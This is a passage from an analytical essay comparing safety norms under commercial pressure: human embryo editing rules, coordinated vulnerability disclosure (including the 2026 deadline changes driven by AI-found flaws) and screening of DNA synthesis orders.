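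Two other problems were more serious for any clinical use. Seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell were mosaics, with different versions of PCSK9 in different cells. Clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells from the layer around the cells that form the fetus, so a good result from a mosaic embryo does not show that the fetus will have the right edit. The second problem was that all 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA instructions for making it stopped developing within a few cell divisions. Of the 25 that received the finished protein, 8 developed much further.

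The final study, which *Nature* published on 9 September, was less encouraging than the preprint. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that base editing sometimes caused large deletions, though far less often than CRISPR-Cas9. Egli said that clinics could not currently use the technique safely, and that he expected the study to discourage people from trying.

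Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* lists Genomic Prediction, which sells genetic tests for IVF embryos, among the research's funders. In the preprint, Jerabek and colleagues thank the company for "resources" for chromosome analysis and disclose that three authors were its employees or shareholders. The other support came from a research institute in Prague, a New York stem cell foundation and a Korean fund.

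Commercial money doesn't explain why the work began. Egli's laboratory first tried to edit human embryos about ten years ago. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) dates the institute's collaboration on the study to 2021, before any of the four companies existed. The institute describes the aim as basic research into how embryos repair their DNA. Its technology transfer office paid for the first two years, so somebody may have hoped for a commercial use, but scientific curiosity is enough to explain the experiment.

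The next stage is more closely connected to a product. Zimmer reports that Nucleus Genomics, which screens IVF embryos and predicts traits such as height and intelligence, will support this work. Nathan Treff, who co-wrote the study, is the company's chief clinical officer. The researchers plan to look for ways to avoid mosaicism and to edit embryos of about 100 cells, the stage at which clinics usually test and freeze them. A clinic would need solutions to both problems before it could sell edited embryos.

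American law increases the influence of companies on this research. For three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions, so scientists who want to continue must turn to a foundation, a foreign institute or a company. The government could stop gain-of-function projects by withdrawing grants, but it can't do the same to Egli's laboratory because it doesn't fund this work there.

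### Whether there was an agreement to break

Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. She thought the Columbia team might have broken it, especially if other scientists accepted the work, and she called the study a gateway to enhancement. Egli disagreed, saying that the experiments had shown toxicity and that nothing could justify that risk without a medical need.

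His reply answers the fear of enhancement well, but it does not settle whether an agreement existed. The history suggests that any agreement was loose. In China, Li, Liu and colleagues had already used base editing on embryos unsuitable for IVF (*Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*, 2017). Columbia and Oregon Health & Science University had both edited human embryos for years. Later in June 2026, Nature Asia announced in *Developmental biology* (2026) that another team had used base editing in human embryos to study a gene essential to early development.

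Perhaps the restraint was narrower than Komor's phrase suggests. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that research on human embryos should aim at a treatment, and that it was unclear whether this study did. On that view, scientists could edit embryos to investigate a disease, but not to show that editing worked. Egli thinks knowledge is a sufficient first goal. If researchers in the same small field disagree this much about what they had agreed to, it makes little sense to say the norm has lapsed. They probably shared a sense of caution that each laboratory interpreted differently.

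Columbia's ethics board and its stem cell committee approved the team's work, and Egli says that an independent ethicist assessed the process. The bioethicist Megan Allyse points out that universities generally review privately funded embryo research in this way although no law requires them to; a company could choose to forgo such review.

### What prevents a pregnancy

The pregnancy rule has much firmer support than the research restraint, and in the United States most of that support comes from the budget rider. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved biological product in people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rider requires the agency to treat any application involving a deliberately modified embryo as if it had never received it, so the trial cannot lawfully start. This restriction applies to private companies as well as universities, unlike the rules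 on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research that the government attached to its grants.

The rider is vulnerable because Congress must renew it every year, as it has done since first including it in the spending law for fiscal 2016. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Opponents need only persuade Congress to omit it once, which is easier than repealing a permanent law. In fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the rider applies only if the full-year spending law repeats it, or while a stopgap law carries the old conditions forward, as stopgaps normally do.

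The rider also goes further than many scientists would like. It blocks American trials of mitochondrial replacement, which Britain allows to prevent certain inherited diseases. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had nonetheless "held a line" while people discussed whether the moratorium should be permanent. He also thought scientists were losing interest in that discussion.

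Many other countries have their own bans. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, of which 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. Many of the remaining countries had no rule permitting or prohibiting such pregnancies, so a company could still ask for permission there.

The Broad Institute's patents provide another control, because the institute bans germline use of its editing tools. The people who wrote the norm also had influence over the patents. Lander led the institute when he called for the 2019 moratorium, and the signatories included Feng Zhang and David Liu, whose laboratories there had developed several of the tools. A company that used one of the tools to make babies without permission could be sued, which would worry its investors even if the FDA did nothing.

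A patent is an imperfect safety rule. It applies only in countries that have granted it, and usually expires 20 years after the application. A company could also look for an editing tool with a different owner. The licensor can change its terms without asking the scientists who supported them. Preventive has an inventor of prime editing among its advisers, but this doesn't give it a licence, because the institution holds the right to license the method.

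### Why the gene therapy industry wanted a moratorium

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body for cell and gene therapy companies, joined two scientific societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, in calling for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The three groups cited safety, a lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* describes the call as significant because the groups represent thousands of scientists and major biotechnology companies.

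Their members also had money to protect. They edit somatic cells, which do not pass DNA to children. The first approved CRISPR treatment, Casgevy for sickle cell disease, reached the American market in 2023, and gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient. If an edited child were born with severe defects, patients and politicians might not distinguish between editing an embryo and editing a sick adult's blood cells.

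The alliance's chairman, Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene therapy company Sangamo, had expressed this fear in *Nature* in 2015. He and four co-authors wrote that a public outcry over germline editing could hinder work on somatic treatments, and they asked scientists to agree not to modify human reproductive cells. One of the co-authors, Fyodor Urnov, was still criticising embryo editing in 2026, when he told Zimmer that the Columbia study gave people who want to improve babies "a how-to manual".

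Fear of a scandal explains the established companies' position better than a wish to keep out a cheaper rival. An embryo edit costing a few thousand dollars could in theory replace a treatment costing millions, but most couples at risk can already prevent these diseases by screening embryos, so editing would take few additional patients away from gene therapy. Fear of a scandal also explains why the industry's interest matched that of the scientists who had wanted a moratorium since 2019.

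The alliance's members do not sell edited embryos, so they would lose very little under the moratorium. Their support is therefore weak evidence that companies will obey a rule that hurts their business. It may still help the moratorium last, because established firms have lobbyists, a reputation with regulators and a continuing reason to object, whereas academic scientists have to fit campaigning around their research.

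### Clinics abroad, right-to-try laws and private money

A company could look for a country where no authority would stop it. Berry raised the possibility of implanting edited embryos abroad, but the foreign plans reported for Bootstrap Bio and Preventive do not necessarily involve a pregnancy. No company is publicly known to have implanted an edited embryo in Próspera or the United Arab Emirates.

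Moving abroad is also difficult. The company would need a good IVF laboratory, doctors willing to risk their licences at home, and parents willing to travel. A government can also turn quickly against an experiment that embarrasses it, as China's did when it imprisoned He Jiankui. But a foreign clinic could avoid the rider and perhaps the Broad Institute's patents, which makes this the most serious gap. A child born there, and eventually that child's children, could travel freely.

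State right-to-try laws look less useful to a company. They let some patients take treatments that the FDA has not approved, and Montana has extended this option to people who are not terminally ill. These laws generally require that a treatment has passed an early safety trial in people. The rider stops a trial of embryo editing from starting in the United States, and a trial of gene editing in adults would show little about embryos. The laws are also written for patients who can consent to the risk, whereas in embryo editing the parents would consent on behalf of someone who does not exist yet. A state might rewrite its law to cover embryo editing, but federal restrictions on unapproved products would remain.

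Private money can pay for preparation, even though it cannot make a trial lawful while the rider lasts. A well-funded company could solve the technical problems, recruit clinicians and campaign against the rider, then move quickly in the first year that Congress failed to renew it. Until then, the pregnancy rule might appear intact because nobody would have broken it.

### The companies' case for open research

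The companies argue that people will try to edit embryos whatever the official bodies recommend, and that doing so openly is safer. Tie told NPR that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". By contrast, He Jiankui worked in secret, so experts had no chance to object before the pregnancies. A company that published its methods would let others find its mistakes before they harmed a child.

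The Columbia study supports part of this. The researchers published their findings of mosaicism, unintended edits and embryo deaths, which give future parents strong reasons to refuse embryo editing. Mikhalchenko also thinks that a focused, well-funded start-up could within a few years find ways to ensure embryos are edited as intended, at least for particular conditions. Academic laboratories without federal grants might take much longer.

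A university team with no treatment to sell can publish bad results more easily than a company that needs good ones to raise its next round of investment. Open research can also help the secretive clinics it is supposed to make unnecessary. If a company publishes a reliable way to avoid mosaicism, a secretive clinic can use it, and would then need less skill than He Jiankui did. Publishing experiments on embryos also does not commit anyone to restraint in starting pregnancies.

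The argument is more convincing from a company that gives up something for it. Origin Genomics does so by promising to work only in the United States, because it cannot lawfully start a clinical trial there while the rider is in force. The promise would be a greater sacrifice if Tie could not withdraw it, for example if investors or a licensor had written it into a contract. Preventive could strengthen its own case by ruling out pregnancies abroad and letting an independent body decide when its evidence was good enough.

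## Vulnerability disclosure in computer security

Computer security researchers have argued over the same trade-off between openness and misuse since the 1980s, because a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can use to break into a system) is useful to anyone who knows about it. Under their norm, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes the details later. Most makers are companies, and other companies pay finders to keep flaws secret, so the norm has faced commercial pressure for most of its history.

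For years many vendors ignored reports of security flaws or tried to hide the flaws, and some took the people who found them to court. In 2005 Mike Lynn quit his job at a security firm shortly before showing the Black Hat conference how to run attack code on Cisco's routers. According to *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, Cisco cut his slides from the conference materials, seized CDs of his research and later took legal action against him and the conference. In 2008 Boston's transport authority won a restraining order days before three MIT students were due to explain a weakness in its tickets. The students' slides leaked anyway, because the authority had included them in its complaint.

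Some researchers responded to this treatment by publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, often without telling the maker. Full disclosure, as they called it, put pressure on makers and let users protect themselves, but it also informed attackers before a fix existed. Demonstrating attack code could also help attackers. David Litchfield showed code for a database flaw at Black Hat in 2002 and later realised that someone might have used it as a template for the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 computers within minutes.

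Makers complained that nobody had given them a chance to respond. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave a maker five working days to reply to a report. It set no deadline for a fix, but a maker that didn't reply could expect the finder to publish. Later policies allowed more time and set a date for publication. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes how most of the industry converged on 90 days, largely under the influence of Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, set up in 2014. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, allows 45 days by default, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders, allows 120.

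### One report, from discovery to publication

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers. An attacker could plant false DNS answers and send a bank's customers to a fake site. Many products shared the flawed design, so Kaminsky had to work with their makers at the same time. If one maker had released a fix early, attackers could have studied it to learn about the flaw and used it against the other makers' customers.

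Kaminsky told a small group of DNS specialists about the flaw, and 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. Vendors then prepared their fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. The details leaked on a blog before Kaminsky could present them at the Black Hat conference. Some researchers criticised him for not publishing at once, while others thought he had acted responsibly.

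Most reports concern one product and come with a deadline. Anthropic, for example, hires outside security firms to reproduce many of the flaws that its AI models find and to write the reports. Under its 2026 policy, if a product's maker has not replied after 30 days, Anthropic turns to an external coordinator. If there is no fix after 90 days, the policy allows Anthropic to publish the flaw. Once a fix is out, Anthropic normally waits another 45 days before sharing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic also posts a code computed from each finding, so outsiders can check that the details it later publishes match what it first recorded.

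### What a secret flaw is worth

Someone who finds a flaw can also sell it. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) divides this trade into three markets. In the white market, identified buyers and sellers trade flaws legally so that makers can fix them. Criminals buy in the black market. The grey market is legal but anonymous, and its buyers, often governments, may want to use the flaws for spying or attacks. These uses usually require that the maker not know about the flaw, so a grey-market sale pays the finder to keep it from the maker, contrary to the disclosure norm.

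Reliable prices for software flaws are scarce and mostly old. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, reported in 2007 that he had sold a flaw in a common Linux program for $50,000, without knowing whether that was a fair price. His acquaintance lost a sale because the software's maker fixed the flaw during the negotiations. In 2012 a broker called the Grugq quoted $100,000 to $250,000 for exploits (programs that make use of a flaw) against Apple's iPhone software. *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, blkstone's (2017) notes on a study by the research organisation RAND, lists prices of $50,000 to $100,000 for most grey-market exploits and up to $300,000 for some. An exploit for Adobe's Flash cost $30,000 to $50,000 on the black market.

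Finders who disclose can earn money too. The security company iDefense began buying flaws in the early 2000s, and the Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. Both passed the flaws to the makers and used their advance knowledge to protect their own customers, so they had a business reason to support disclosure. In 2009 three researchers, including Miller, launched the slogan "No More Free Bugs", arguing that makers should not profit from unpaid work. Many makers now run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reports. Zrahia notes that a previously unknown flaw can be worth six figures or more in both the white and black markets.

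Selling a flaw on the grey market usually takes more work and carries more risk than reporting it for a bounty. A grey-market buyer usually wants a reliable exploit and exclusive use of it, whereas a bounty may require only a convincing report. The seller also has to find a trustworthy buyer, may pay a broker about 15%, and can lose everything if somebody else reports the flaw first. For an ordinary flaw, a smaller bounty may be the better deal. The temptation to sell is greatest for the few flaws that give access to a widely used phone.

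Bounties strengthen the norm of telling the maker quickly, because a bounty platform pays only the first person to report a flaw and finders compete to be first. But they often remove the other half of the norm, eventual publication. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that most bounty programmes still let the company decide whether the details ever become public, and that some private programmes require permanent silence. A maker can therefore pay to remove the deadline for publication. Where this happens, the norm has narrowed for a commercial reason, since the risk to users does not explain why a paid finder should keep quiet for longer than an unpaid one.

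### How many flaws stay outside the norm

Nobody knows what share of known security flaws their finders withhold from vendors. Calculating it would require counting the flaws held by every government, broker and criminal, and knowing how many of those flaws are held by more than one of them. American officials have long refused to say how many they hold, according to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*.

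RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (lead author Ablon) studied one private research group's collection of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. In that period, 40% of the flaws became public, and the average flaw survived for 6.9 years. Brown, an exploit seller, disputed this in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that the typical life was closer to one year and the maximum three. Both accounts could be right about the exploits they cover, because different buyers want flaws in different products. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that RAND's sample was small and perhaps unusual.

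So the norm applies to people who choose to report vulnerabilities, and an unknown number of people who find them never do. Its survival among those who do report is still informative, because they could have sold their findings or published them immediately.

### Why the deadline lasted

Someone who finds a flaw can enforce the disclosure deadline alone, by publishing the flaw if the company ignores the report. A biologist who objects to a colleague's experiment needs a journal, funder or regulator to stop it. In early 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to fix it. Microsoft argued that researchers should keep flaws private until a fix is available, and Google replied that it had followed its policy. Google lost little by enforcing the deadline and may even have gained from embarrassing a competitor, so commercial rivalry probably made its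 threat to publish more believable. The fixed deadline also made it easier for Google to answer the charge of favouritism.

Makers have reasons to accept the arrangement. A private report gives them the results of expensive testing and some time to use them, and the flaw remains even if they refuse to cooperate. Finders also lose little by following the norm. A researcher who waits 90 days normally still gets the credit, and no customer goes to a competitor in the meantime. In the earlier model of competing firms, each defection gave every other firm more to lose by waiting, whereas one researcher's decision to publish early does not give another more to lose by waiting over a different flaw.

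Written rules now support the practice. Microsoft worked on an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, which in 2014 set out how makers should receive reports and tell users about fixes. Some companies also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules and respect its published deadline. This reduces the kind of legal risk Lynn faced, but it also gives the company influence over how long researchers stay silent.

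The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 turns part of the norm into law. From September 2026 it requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From December 2027 manufacturers must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure. The Act does not oblige independent finders to report anything, so it does little about the grey market.

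### How secrets get out early

Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, under which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps it secret until an agreed date. In 2009 researchers were privately preparing a fix for a flaw in TLS, which protects web traffic, when an engineer at the software company SAP described the problem on a public mailing list. A working exploit against Twitter appeared within days. In 2012 attack code for a serious Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese-language forum. The code came from a Microsoft programme that gave security companies advance information so they could protect their customers.

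Larger groups are more likely to leak, for the same reason that the unilateralist's curse grows with the number of people able to act. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 15% in a group of 16 and 63% in a group of 100.

An embargo can also fail without a leak. In May 2026 the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, planned to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret until 12 May. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* reports that a developer named Trevor, while studying another flaw, worked out related attacks from public changes to the code. That ended the embargo on 7 May, before full patches were ready. Because Linux is open source and anyone can read its code, its developers can hardly repair it in private.

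### The shorter deadlines of 2026

From 2021, Project Zero gave makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, then allowed 30 more for users to install the fix. Its November 2026 policy abolished the extra 30 days. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the maker has fixed it, and its own judgement of whether a fix works no longer affects publication. The 90-day window will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero can still publish sooner if the maker asks or the details are already public. It follows a separate policy for flaws that attackers are already using, and grants rare exceptions for hardware.

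Silvanovich gives two reasons for the new policy besides attackers' faster discovery of flaws. Attackers can use AI to study a fix and build an exploit almost immediately, so staying silent about a flaw after it is fixed protects users very little. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. It argues that the old disclosure windows were based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. It will contact an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence instead of 30, and will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. Its window for flaws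 already under attack remains seven days.

The two policies differ on some points. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a fix before sharing full technical details, although Project Zero considers that wait nearly useless. Anthropic also gives makers more time for less serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw. Both views on severity could be reasonable if one is based on damage and the other on the likelihood of discovery, since a minor flaw does less damage even when attackers find it just as quickly.

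When Project Zero consulted vendors, they objected that cutting the disclosure window immediately would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that staff might fix whatever had the nearest deadline and neglect worse flaws reported under a more lenient policy, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Because of these concerns, Project Zero is shortening the window in steps. Red Hat, which sells Linux software, had made a more general objection a few weeks earlier in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), which argued that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

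### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

The case for a shorter window depends largely on rediscovery. RAND estimated that outsiders find and publish 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws in a year. If the yearly chance is *r* and stays constant, the chance of rediscovery within *t* days is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365).

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Within 90 days | Within 60 days | Within 30 days |
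|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 15.7% | 10.8% | 5.5% |

At the rediscovery rate RAND reports, shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent fewer than one flaw in a hundred from being rediscovered before publication. If the rate were 50% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the shorter deadline would prevent this for about one flaw in ten.

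Ablon measured rediscovery over 90-day periods directly and found a rate of 0.87%, not the 1.4% that a constant chance would imply. Both figures count only flaws that somebody found again and made public. They leave out attackers who found a flaw and quietly used it, so the danger to users may have been higher than either figure.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a rival study, found more duplication. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, 12.7% had more than one discoverer, and the share for Google's Android was 21.9%. These are shares of a dataset, not yearly rates, so they can't be used directly in the formula. For Android and Google's browser Chrome, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. If duplicates still arrive that early, publishing after 30 days instead of 90 would prevent fewer than 40% of them, compared with about two thirds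 under the constant-rate calculation at 50% a year.

Reports from 2026 suggest that rediscovery has become more common. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted that duplicates now arrived daily, which had never happened before. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, said that different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes how two teams independently found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

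The security company Echo gave three AI models the same code from three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that of 121 potential flaws, 20 turned up in two models' results and only one in all three. The single flaw common to all three seems to suggest little duplication, but 17% of the flaws had at least two discoverers after a single exercise, which is high compared with RAND's 5.7% in a year. The comparison is rough, because Echo pointed every model at the same three projects, while real finders spread out over thousands. But many real finders use the same model, which probably produces more duplicates than using different ones.

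More rediscovery justifies a shorter window only if makers respond by working faster, because publication tells every attacker about a flaw that may still be open. Suppose finders report 1,000 flaws and the yearly chance of rediscovery is 50%. Other people would find about 157 of them before publication under a 90-day window and about 55 under a 30-day window, or 102 fewer. But if makers would fix 950 within 90 days and only 850 within 30, the shorter window would also leave 150 flaws open on publication day instead of 50. The 100 extra open flaws roughly match the number of rediscoveries avoided, but they probably do more harm, since some of those who rediscover a flaw are honest researchers and publication reaches everybody.

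### The burden on maintainers

Companies can hire more engineers to meet a deadline, but much of the world's software depends on open-source projects whose maintainers, who review and repair the code, are often volunteers. Tarreau said reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in 2026. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

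Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, according to its public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The models included Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had limited because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the possible flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, or about 12% of those reported. Some of the unfixed ones had been reported recently, and some may not have been real, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an independent check.

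Some of this work is wasted. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities and so competes with Anthropic for attention, but the comparison uses Anthropic's published records.

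In a passage reposted by longform.social, Anthropic acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. It now promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many reports, and to include a suggested fix where it can. It also offers free scanning and six months of free access to Claude, which helps maintainers and introduces them to a product they may later pay for.

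Developer Greg Dahlman told iTnews that AI had greatly reduced the work of finding flaws without equally reducing the work of fixing them, and that shorter embargoes would not correct this. The PHP case supports his concern. Two teams found the flaw with modern tools and OpenAI helped with the response, but the work still took two months, twice as long as the window that Anthropic will soon allow for serious flaws. OpenAI afterwards proposed a five-stage process in which maintainers confirm and fix a flaw, then tell a few affected organisations, then governments, then more distributors and operators, and publish guidance once a fix is out. Telling people in stages limits how long a large group must keep the secret. OpenAI left open how long the window should be.

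Some maintainers would rather give up secrecy for flaws that AI finds. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume anyone could find such a flaw and to stop handling it under embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers facing similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree.

### Decay or adaptation

The 2026 cuts to disclosure windows look more like an adaptation of the norm than a weakening of it. They make things harder for companies that sell software, including Google, and finders must still report privately first. If pressure from software makers had weakened the norm, windows would probably have become longer or vulnerabilities would have gone unpublished, as has happened in many bounty programmes.

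The cuts also largely pass the test for a norm that people revised because the evidence changed. Project Zero and Anthropic both named the assumption that had failed, and kernel maintainers with no AI model to sell confirmed that duplicates had become common. But nobody has shown that rediscovery is now frequent enough to justify 30 days in particular. Project Zero's decision to stop making publication depend on a fix is different, because it was partly meant to save staff time. A heavier workload is a good reason to simplify a policy, but it is not evidence that users are safer.

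Commercial motives could still play a part, because companies that sell AI benefit when their models find impressive flaws, and a shorter window lets them publicize those flaws sooner. So far, though, Anthropic has erred toward publishing late. When it announced the new policy, it admitted that some serious flaws had passed its existing 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. That was probably kind to overworked volunteers, but it also weakens the threat of publication that makes the deadline effective, especially just before the deadline becomes much harder to meet.

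Stanley's proposal would be a more fundamental change. If maintainers handled every AI-found flaw in public, private reporting would end for what may soon be most flaws. Their reason would be that these flaws are no longer secret, so reporting them privately serves no purpose. The Echo results suggest that the change would be premature, since most of the potential flaws there appeared in only one model's results.

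### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had discovered, during tests of models it had not yet released, that some cryptographic methods used online have mathematical weaknesses. No maker can patch a flaw of that kind. Users have to switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are not affected.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to reveal and when. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, issued a statement with two other government bodies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat to it. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum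 methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later the companies identified themselves, but they did not disclose which algorithms were affected, what methods they had used, or exactly when they had made the discoveries. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Each company gave up the credit for a major result, at least for now, even though the other had a similar one. A race for prestige should make such restraint difficult. It may have helped that both had told the same government, which could reassure each that the other was also waiting. The companies acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States also do such research, so neither can rely on everyone else to keep quiet.

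Ordinary disclosure was effective because it set a date for publishing the details. The companies in this arrangement announced no date, so a bank or foreign government that is slow to change its systems faces no deadline from them. The American government helps decide when to publish, and one of its agencies can use such weaknesses against foreign targets. The government's call for a faster move suggests that it puts protecting American systems first, but outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or whether secrecy is still necessary.

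## Screening of DNA orders by synthesis companies

Under their industry's safety norm, companies that make DNA to order should check whether an ordered sequence could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A company that follows this norm can lose a sale, because a customer who dislikes the questions, the wait or the price can go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Security researchers, by contrast, seldom lose anything to a competitor when they delay publishing a flaw.

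### From Church's proposal to a shared protocol

In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, built an infectious poliovirus from commercially available pieces of DNA. Two years later George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, circulated a proposal to screen every DNA order for similarity to the pathogens and toxins that American law already controlled. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines and their chemicals, and a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, call Church's proposal one of the first of its kind, although the company Blue Heron was already testing screening software.

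Companies adopted the screening, which each could do alone, but not the clearinghouse, which would have required rivals to share information about their customers.

The companies had their own reasons to act. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for rules they considered sensible, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

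Price competition nearly weakened the screening norm before the industry had agreed on it. By 2009 a group of German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to review worrying matches, an expensive step. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest suppliers, announced a faster and cheaper alternative in which a computer would check orders against a list without human review. Critics objected that many firms' existing checks were better, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the plan.

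In November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol required an expert to review possible matches to a pathogen or toxin. The founding announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, lists five parts: screening sequences, screening customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting suspicious orders, and obeying relevant laws. Criticism was evidently enough to defeat a cheaper standard when a few well-known firms dominated the market. The trade publication GEN reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes.

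The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. The IGSC still represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, so most suppliers are probably not members.

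### What a check costs

Comparing a sequence with a database is now cheap, and suppliers can get free software to do it. Checking the customer costs more, because somebody may have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. A supplier can spread this cost over repeat orders, but each company a researcher buys from has to do its own check.

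DNA has become much cheaper. According to IFP, the poliovirus project of 2002 cost $300,000, and the equivalent material would now cost less than $1,000. The price of an expert's time has not fallen as much. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, suppliers and others said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA.

Suppliers get little in return for what they spend on screening. If screening prevents an epidemic, everyone benefits, including the customers of companies that never screen. If a supplier sells DNA to the wrong person, investigators may be unable to trace it back to the supplier. No one is known to have made a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so a firm can easily conclude that its own risk is negligible. According to a British cost-benefit analysis cited by IFP, mandatory screening would return an estimated £3.50 to society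 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics, but a supplier cannot charge for that benefit.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a provider that skips it may win the order. As in the five-firm example, each supplier that doesn't screen makes screening more costly for the others. Gammack gives no figure for lost sales, though, and most customers have nothing to hide. Because checks have become cheaper, delays and wrongly flagged orders may now put companies that screen at a greater commercial disadvantage than the fee for each check does.

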